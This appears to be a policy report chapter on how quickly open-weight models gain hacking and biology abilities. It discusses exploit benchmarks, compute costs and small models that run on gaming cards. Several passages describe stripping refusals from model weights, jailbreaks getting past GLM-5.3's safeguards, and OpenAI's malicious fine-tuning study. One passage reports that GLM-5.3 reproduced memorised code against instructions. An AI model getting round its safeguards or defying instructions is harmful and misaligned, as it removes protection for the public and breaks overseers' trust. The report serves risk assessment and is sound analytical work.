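| Z.ai | partial credit, three rounds combined | 54.4% | GLM-5.2 24.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | partial credit, one attempt | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 32.6% |

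Most of the difference between 12 and 61 per cent comes from the scoring. If a model has a 12 per cent chance of a complete exploit on every attempt, whatever the flaw, counting only the best of three attempts raises its chance to 32 per cent (1 − 0.88^3). In practice the rise is smaller, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the easier flaws. Partial credit adds points for incomplete exploits.

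Results for Mythos Preview differ in the same way. Anthropic, combining two versions of the test, reported earlier that the model had achieved arbitrary code execution at least once on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51 per cent. Its success rate per attempt in September was 14 per cent. Success within several attempts matters more for an attacker who can check whether an exploit works and try again, while an attacker with only one chance at a target needs a high rate per attempt.

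The testers also chose different models for comparison. Anthropic used a model from the spring, while CAISI used the best US models at the time of its test. GLM-5.3 can therefore be roughly equal to Mythos Preview and still be about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The US models had an advantage that ordinary users don't get because, as Vonk notes, CAISI and Anthropic both tested them with their safeguards switched off.

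### How the test software changed the result

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, reports that the model initially averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found from the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that controlled the model's reasoning mode and how the test software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22.

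GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in 7 of the 41 tasks (17 per cent), with one attempt at each. That is slightly above the rate in Anthropic's test, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated the model's skill at this task, despite its commercial interest. The comparison with Mythos Preview still depends on Anthropic's own figures. The whole test would have cost $679 at Z.ai's prices, or about $97 for each complete exploit.

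The jump from 0.61 to 8.34 also shows how easily a tester can underestimate an open-weight model. People who download it can keep changing the software around it until the model works well. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports the institute's warning that failure under one set of conditions does not prove a model lacks the capability.

Other features of ExploitBench make GLM-5.3 look more dangerous than it is. The test runs V8 alone, whereas a real browser has further protections, including a sandbox that confines a hijacked program. An exploit that earns full marks doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the victim's computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them or finished exploits during training.

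Irregular tested for this kind of memorisation by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking GLM-5.3 to find them, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Memorised code helped GLM-5.3 in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the company examined, either as an early clue or as support for something the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so this doesn't make GLM-5.3 weaker than its rivals. But success on well-known programs is less evidence that a model can find flaws in private software that no model has seen.

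Irregular's main test required GLM-5.3 to carry out whole attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to plan a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one machine to others and extracted the target data. It failed the other ten, so it is far from a reliable substitute for a skilled intruder.

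### The cost of removing the refusals

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, even though Irregular used the official version. The model is more likely to refuse openly malicious requests. In Anthropic's test, the unaltered model refused more than 90 per cent of the clearly harmful requests.

Anthropic then altered the weights to remove this behaviour. According to Vonk, the work took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and cost roughly $4,400. The altered model refused 2 to 12 per cent of the same kind of request and did as well as before on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, for less than $200.

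To compare this with the cost of creating the model, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the rate used earlier for training:

- 2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP
- 3.2 × 10^21 ÷ 6.8 × 10^24 ≈ 0.05 per cent

For the practised team, the share is about 0.013 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, because the pre-training figure leaves out all of Z.ai's post-training and chips often run below the training rate on other jobs. Even if Anthropic's chips were H100s running at their full advertised speed, the share for 2,200 hours would be 0.11 per cent. So under any reasonable assumption, removing the refusals took at most about a thousandth of the pre-training compute.

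The work also needs little hardware. If it fits on one eight-chip server, 2,200 GPU-hours take eleven and a half days and 600 take about three. A limit on training compute would have to be extremely low to cover such a job, and would then also cover much harmless research.

Only one person has to remove the model's safeguards, because others can then download the altered version. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work could not prevent this, and a longer delay might not have either, unless the company had found a defence that survives changes to the weights. Some developers are trying to build such defences by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

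Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference comes from hosting, because users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights. A government can also order the provider to restrict access, as the United States did in June 2026. An order to Z.ai would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

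### The case for giving the model to defenders

Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for repairing software. It launched the model with OpenVuln, a service that scans code repositories for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, says the model could let companies check their systems more cheaply. They can also run it on their own machines, so a bank or hospital doesn't have to send its private code to an AI provider.

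Z.ai supports this case with results from its work with more than ten security teams. Yicai reports that since GLM-5.2, they have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browsers. They rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high risk and began reporting them to China's national databases for repair. These counts cover the work of many people using several tools, so they don't measure what GLM-5.3 can do alone.

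Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit, but disagree about timing. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. This is an example of the "critical period" that Heim and Pilz describe, in which defenders can use a leading model before others catch up. It lasted about four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, while Z.ai's own partners had two weeks.

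A head start helps only if defenders can repair the flaws they find, and that takes human work. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the Italian company Noze, cites the paper behind CyberGym, a test of how well AI finds software flaws. AI agents in that paper caused 759 crashes in real programs, and people had to sort through them to confirm nine previously unknown flaws. Attackers also have to sort through crashes, but they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to repair every flaw and then wait for users to install the updates.

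### Doubts about the alarm

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is a prominent critic of calls to restrict open-weight models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, summarises Lambert's argument of 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban.

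It is some evidence, but investigators often take more than a month to understand an attack. A model on an attacker's own machine also leaves no records with a provider that could reveal its role. Serious attacks could therefore have happened without anyone linking them to GLM-5.3.

Lambert had argued after the announcement of Mythos Preview that weights alone do not give someone a model's full abilities. According to 4o4-ai's summary, he says users also need the computing power and tools to run it. The Japanese test supports his point about tools, since three wrong settings made GLM-5.3 look almost useless. Computing power is a weaker obstacle for this model. A server that can run it costs $16 an hour, and someone who doesn't want to run it themselves can pay a hosting company for the tokens needed to produce a complete exploit.

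The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who took over a victim's cloud account and ran an open-weight model there instead of buying or renting hardware. The chips are then in an ordinary data centre and registered to a legitimate customer, so a search for suspicious buyers of AI hardware would not find the attacker.

The DeepLearning.AI article also suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a joint US and British test in July in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. This was reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 later succeeded on seven flaws in the Japanese test. The article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Like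 Anthropic, OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

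## Models that run on one gaming graphics card

GLM-5.3 requires a server, or an expensive home machine that runs it slowly. Gaming graphics cards are cheaper and far more common. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, sold for under $2,500 in August 2025. It has 32 GB of memory, about 4 per cent of what GLM-5.3's 8-bit weights need. For one card to run a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills, that model would have to be much smaller than GLM-5.3.

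### Epoch AI's measurement

In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI measured how long such delays have been. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, who did the work, first calculated the largest model that fits on the card:

memory needed = weights + key-value cache + overhead

They assumed 4-bit weights, which take up 0.54 bytes each in practice, and set aside 6.6 GiB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for the software. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB (one GiB is about 1.07 GB), which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. For the period before the RTX 5090, they used the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, and set the limit at 28 billion.

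They then compared the best open-weight models within these limits with the best models of any kind. For each of four measures, they fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the two lines as the delay.

| Measure | Content | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
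| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

One example in their data is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba released in July 2025. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models in the world when it came out in December 2024, had scored 52.

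Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, because voters there ask their own questions and developers have no fixed set to train for. But the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

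### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists the organisation's studies on the subject, has no later measurement for home hardware. Published scores allow two rough checks:

- Google released Gemma 4 31B on 2 April 2026, and it scored 85.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The first model to exceed that score in Epoch AI's 2025 data was Grok 4, from July 2025, about nine months earlier.
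- Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has 147.3, so the delay was at least ten months.

Both results are towards the upper end of the 2025 range, but neither is precise. Leading models score so close together on GPQA Diamond that one point can change the result by months. Qwen 3.5 Flash's uncertainty range, 141 to 151, is wider than the difference between the scores of o3 and GPT-5.

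Ahmad Osman, who works on running models locally, expects a longer wait. In his conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), described on the page *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, he forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so that means December 2027 at the earliest. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, so the full delay between those models and comparable ones on a single card would be close to two years.

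### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation is the most direct way to fit a model onto the card. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 16 bits per weight, 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. The 8-bit version would leave only 2 GB for the cache and the software, which is too little for most work, while the 4-bit version leaves about half the card's memory free.

To quantise a model, software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and stores one scale factor for each group. It stores each weight as a small whole number, and multiplying that number by the scale factor gives roughly the original value. Four bits allow only 16 different whole numbers, so the rounding is coarse. The scale factors also take up space, so a 4-bit weight needs slightly more than half a byte.

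Rounding does less damage to some parts of a model than to others. Meta used this in Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters released on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that tried many ways of giving 4, 5 or 6 bits to each of 418 parts of the model and kept the versions whose predictions stayed closest to the original's. The winning version used 4 bits for 51 parts, 5 bits for 130 and 6 bits for 237.

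| Version of Muse Glimmer | Size of the language model | Average bits per weight | Average accuracy on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 GB | 16 | 75.7% |
| For 32 GB cards | 19.7 GB | 5.6 | 75.6% |
| For 24 GB cards | 16.8 GB | 4.8 | 74.8% |

Meta calls both small versions "4-bit", but dividing their size by the language model's 27.8 billion weights gives a higher average number of bits per weight, as shown in the table. The loss of quality is barely measurable at this level, but it grows quickly with stronger compression, as in Unsloth's 3-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash. Quantisation can therefore make a model three or four times smaller with little loss, but it cannot make GLM-5.3 fit on a gaming card, because that would leave only a third of a bit for each of its 744 billion weights.

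### Fewer active parameters

A mixture-of-experts design makes a model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports that an RTX 5090 generated 75 tokens per second with the 16.8 GB version. Muse Glimmer is a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token, so the graphics card had to read almost 1.3 terabytes per second. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, is about the same size but has only 3 billion active parameters, so the graphics card reads about a tenth as much for each token.

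Meta considered this design for Muse Glimmer and rejected it. Its researchers trained series of increasingly large test models, some dense and some with one in eight or one in sixteen experts active, and planned each full-size version to fit in 32 GB. The dense models, which use all their weights, needed 2 to 2.5 times less training compute for the same quality, so a dense model is the better choice when memory is the limit.

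The opposite holds for a home computer with plenty of slow memory. SlavikF's machine could run GLM-5.2 from ordinary memory only because so few of the model's weights are active for each token. Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the graphics card. It says that including setups like SlavikF's, or stronger quantisation, would shorten the delay modestly but reduce speed or quality.

### How a large model trains a small one

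Distillation improves what a small model can do with the weights it has. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. In distillation, a large model called the teacher supplies a probability for each possible next token, and a smaller student learns to match these probabilities. After "the nurse gave the patient a", a web page contains just one continuation. The teacher might give "glass" 30 per cent, "dose" 25 per cent and "blanket" 10 per cent, so the student learns more from the same sentence. Training reduces a quantity called the KL divergence:

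sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely.

A simpler method uses only text that the teacher has written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers, together with small models trained on R1's written reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 33 billion parameters, scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's distilled version of it scored 62 and 74 per cent. By May, DeepSeek had distilled a newer R1 into a model of 8 billion parameters that scored 61 and 74 per cent, about the same scores with a quarter of the memory.

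Meta used both methods to train Muse Glimmer from a much larger closed model, Muse Spark:

1. In pre-training, the student learned to match Muse Spark's probabilities for the 256 likeliest next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 202,048. Leaving out the other tokens distorts the result slightly, so for the last 5 per cent of this stage Meta trained the student on the actual text.
2. Meta then added synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents using tools, and extended the longest texts from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.
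3. Next, the student trained on records of Muse Spark completing tasks. Meta kept only records with high rewards and removed any that revealed the teacher's identity.
4. Finally, the student attempted tasks itself, and Muse Spark supplied its probabilities at every step. The student thereby learned how to recover from its own mistakes, which seldom occur in the teacher's records. Meta combined this stage with reinforcement learning.

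Muse Glimmer beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B on most benchmarks in Meta's tests, including a tool-use test, where it scored 75.5 to Qwen's 62.5. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it ranks slightly behind Qwen3.6 on the independent Artificial Analysis index. This difference is a reason to be careful with developers' own scores for small models.

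A model that runs on one card can still take a large cluster to train. Meta planned the dense design for about 550 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 15 trillion tokens in total. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this, more than a third of the estimate for GLM-5.2. Finishing within half a year would take about 400 of the data-centre chips assumed earlier, in addition to everything Meta used for Muse Spark.

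Fine-tuning an existing small model on a teacher model's answers takes far less compute. By the same formula, training a 33-billion-parameter model once on a billion tokens of answers would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which an eight-chip server could do in about 17 hours.

### Copying a capability without the weights

A customer can send many questions to a hosted model, save the replies and train a student model on them, while the hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers. The provider can therefore lose part of its lead even if it protects its weights perfectly. This makes distillation another way for capabilities to spread, besides theft, publication and independent training at full cost.

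A customer has less to work with than Meta had. Meta could record Muse Spark's probabilities and have it assess the student's own attempts token by token, whereas a customer usually receives only finished text. The provider may also hide the model's detailed reasoning, which DeepSeek used to train its small models, or close accounts that send suspiciously many requests. The provider's safeguards apply too, so if a hosted model refuses to write exploits, nobody can collect exploits from it directly. General skill in programming and planning is harder to withhold, because ordinary customers pay for it.

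### Open-weight models of any size

Open-weight models that aren't limited to one card follow the best closed models more closely. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average delay at three months, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the delay had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The delay also varies by skill, and Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for hacking.

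*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest figures. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the delay had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

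Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per weight, they take up 1,500 GB, the combined memory of 47 gaming cards. A capability tends to reach open-weight models that need a large server after about three or four months, and models that fit on a single card after six to twelve months. Shrinking the capability seems to take between a few months and most of a year, though the two delays are measured too differently to subtract one from the other exactly.

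This estimate comes from general benchmarks, and hacking skill may take longer to reach a gaming card. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If hacking skill followed the same timetable, models that run on one gaming card would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits between autumn 2026 and spring 2027.

### Puri's study of harm from small models

Some harmful uses need much less skill. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined how much hardware they take. Puri defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters and argues that rules based on computing power largely don't cover such models.

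Puri first measured how fast models have shrunk, using more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. For each date, he took all the models whose average score on six tests exceeded a given threshold and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a threshold of 35 per cent, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so his data include no 2026 models. Puri also warns that a model with high benchmark scores may not be useful.

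The second part of the study estimates the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images. Puri based each campaign on a real case, such as automated accounts that published about 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit, and broke the campaign down into texts, images and audio clips. He measured the operations and memory traffic for each kind of item on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. He then ran simulations with different model sizes, text lengths and image resolutions.

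Most of the resulting ranges fell within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple desktop with an M2 Ultra chip. The capacity of ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says such a cluster would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

At 75 tokens per second, Muse Glimmer running on one RTX 5090 would write 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each (5 million tokens in total) in about 18 and a half hours. With the small extra model that Meta supplies to guess several tokens ahead, it averages 233 tokens per second and would take about six hours.

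Puri also profiled legitimate work, including protein structure prediction, speech transcription for call centres and the training of recommendation systems. Each of these tasks took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much ordinary research and business. He suggests testing models for dangerous abilities, building automated defences, marking AI-generated content and guarding the physical materials an attacker would need.

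The simulation assumes that small models do the job well enough, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. He cites one experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group, and two others in which people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 per cent of the time. But nobody in his study carried out a campaign. Operators also need accounts that a platform doesn't delete and an audience that pays attention, which may be harder to get than the posts. The historical campaigns he uses took place without today's language models, so a small model may mainly save wages.

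### What small models still lose

A small model can store fewer facts than a large one. Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3 and Google's Gemma 4 31B on biology and chemistry tests. Kimi K3, from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, is about a hundred times as large as Muse Glimmer.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hazardous biology, multiple choice | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
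| ProtocolQA, laboratory procedures | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |
| VCT, practical virology | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| MBCT, practical molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |

The small models do almost as well as Kimi K3 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They fall further behind on the practical tests, which better reflect the help a novice would need when an experiment fails, though Gemma 4 is still less than five points behind in virology. A small model can also search the internet for facts it lacks, but its searches leave traces with other companies, and published papers often omit practical details.

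Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats", partly because larger open-weight models are more capable. This comparison doesn't account for hardware. Kimi K3 needs a large server, while Muse Glimmer runs on a gaming card, so people who could not run Kimi K3 privately can get a somewhat weaker capability from Muse Glimmer. How much this matters depends on how many of them would be unwilling to rent a server.

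Long tasks are the other weakness. Muse Glimmer scored only 23.5 per cent on a test of handling bank customers' requests, and this was the best result of the three small models Meta compared. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If every step must succeed, a model that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task about nine times in ten, while one that gets 99 per cent right completes it about one time in three.

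Memory limits used to make long tasks even harder. Epoch AI calculated that 20,000 tokens of reasoning would need 15 GiB of cache, which would cut the largest usable model from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs need far less. By Raschka's figures, Muse Glimmer's cache takes up 52 KiB per token, so 128,000 tokens need at most 6.5 GiB, the same amount Epoch AI had allowed for 8,000 tokens.

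Fraud and disinformation need neither broad knowledge nor long plans, so small models' losses in these areas do little to prevent them. These losses matter more for biological weapons and attacks on whole computer networks, but less for single exploits, which an attacker can test and retry.

There is little direct evidence on how well models that run on a single card can hack. Meta rated Muse Glimmer's cyber risk as "moderate or lower" without assessing it separately, because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had received the same rating. That reasoning covers the model as Meta released it, not versions that other people train further.

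## gpt-oss: adding dangerous skills by further training

Further training can make a released model more dangerous by uncovering an ability it has but doesn't show (for instance, by removing its refusals) or by adding one it lacks. The difference affects how much training hardware a malicious group needs. Uncovering an ability takes little compute; removing GLM-5.3's refusals took at most about a thousandth of its pre-training compute. If adding an ability took as little, a group could download a harmless model and make it dangerous on a single server.

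Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested whether further training could add dangerous skills. The model has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. OpenAI stored most of them at about 4 bits each, so the model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

### Why OpenAI trained its own model for misuse

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and measured the result. They call this training *malicious fine-tuning*.

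OpenAI judged the result against its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to that level, and whether the release would add to the dangerous capabilities that open-weight models already had. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but the study left this out because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

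### The training and what it might cost

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its scores on general tests held up. This version had no new training in biology or hacking, so it shows what the model could already do but had refused to.

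They then trained a separate version for each domain:

- Biology: the model practised on question sets and expert material, searched the web, and looked for mistakes that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols.
- Hacking: the model practised on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared program or file to find a hidden piece of text.

The paper doesn't give the compute used for this training. It only describes the attacker it simulates, a skilled group with a strong training system and a budget for chips of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does give a figure for the original training, 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, the two can be compared:

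| | Chip-hours | Share of original training | Chips needed to finish in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, about $4.2 million | 2.1 million | 100% | 480 |
| Attacker with $1 million | 500,000 | 24% | 114 |
| Attacker with $9 million | 4.5 million | 214% | 1,030 |

Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks both the expertise and the compute to create a model like gpt-oss from scratch. But at these prices, an attacker spending near the top of the budget could afford the chips for the final training run, so the remaining obstacles would be expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

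At the useful rate assumed earlier, 2.1 million chip-hours come to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the model has few active parameters and would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, more than three times as many as GLM-5. The attacker with $1 million would get 7 × 10^23 FLOP at the same rate. That is over two hundred times as much as Anthropic used to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, but the attacker's 114 chips would draw only about 140 kilowatts and fit in a small server room. Even an expensive attempt to add a skill could therefore fall outside a rule that covers only large clusters.

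### Biology: mostly uncovered ability

OpenAI compared the trained model with human experts who have doctorates in biology, with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the model card, so the two sets of results differ slightly.

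| Test | Experts' score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | higher | lower |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | lower | 1 point higher |
| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | lower | lower |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | lower | lower |

The 80 per cent in the second row is the score of the experts' most common answers. A high-scoring individual expert got 63 per cent, and every model in the comparison scored higher than that.

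The largest gain came on the long written answers. The released model scored about zero there because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the biology version's improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Removing refusals exposes knowledge the model already had, while browsing supplies facts that the weights don't contain. Any attacker with an internet connection can add browsing.

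Finding mistakes in protocols is a better test of whether OpenAI could add a skill. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts on this task, so the researchers created training data specifically for it. The model still scored below the experts' 54 per cent. OpenAI reports that all the models, including o3, also scored below the median expert's 42 per cent.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The measured lead over DeepSeek's model is probably larger than the real one, because OpenAI had not put the other open-weight models through malicious fine-tuning.

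Another comparison suggests that more biology text would not have quickly improved the model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training but made no such cut for its closed model o4-mini. Once both models had learned not to refuse, they scored about the same on biology. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence about what an attacker could gain by restoring the data.

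### Hacking: almost no gain

Training on hacking challenges made little difference. On professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept out of training, the hacking version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. On five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, no model, including o3, succeeded without help.

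Unlike in biology, refusals weren't hiding any ability, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Browsing also helped little. The model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and what it found helped in only 4 per cent.

Most of the failures came from general mistakes rather than a lack of hacking skill. The model misjudged time limits, made errors using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in these general skills, and 264 extra exercises added little.

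It is also hard to add a missing skill through reinforcement learning, which can only build on successes. If a model fails every attempt at a simulated attack, the training has no successful behavior to strengthen. A trainer can get around this by starting with easier tasks or by showing the model worked solutions. Wallace and colleagues tried using successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, but this brought no improvement. None of the additional methods they tried improved results by more than four percentage points.

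An attacker can also simply try many times. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a formula to the model's results:

share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how much the attempts differ. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each new attempt helps less. By this formula, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That could be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers. On someone else's live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

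Z.ai added hacking skill to GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, but has not disclosed how much compute this took. The gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 cases suggest that adding a skill takes much more compute than removing refusals, though nobody has measured how much more.

### How firm the limit is

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain even after this training. Few attackers in 2025 had staff or training systems as good as OpenAI's, so the result is a reasonable estimate of the most an outsider with a similar budget could have achieved.

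Attackers might exceed this limit. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and had gaps, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that further pre-training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more. The limit also applies only to 2025, because the weights of gpt-oss are still available and an attacker can now train them with newer methods or on the answers of better models.

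METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI and points to another gap, which is that the study assumes a single attacker. METR was not asked to consider better-resourced groups. In its example, a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the new weights, which other people then train further. Only the last group has to intend harm, and it pays for only a small part of the training.

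The verdict "below High" also depends on OpenAI's unpublished threshold for High. OpenAI used o3 for comparison, and METR describes o3 as close to High. o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but not on the one about mistakes in published protocols, so the verdict depended heavily on that test. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

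METR's review changed the study. For example, OpenAI added the training data on faulty protocols at METR's suggestion. METR made 17 recommendations and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones. But METR could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

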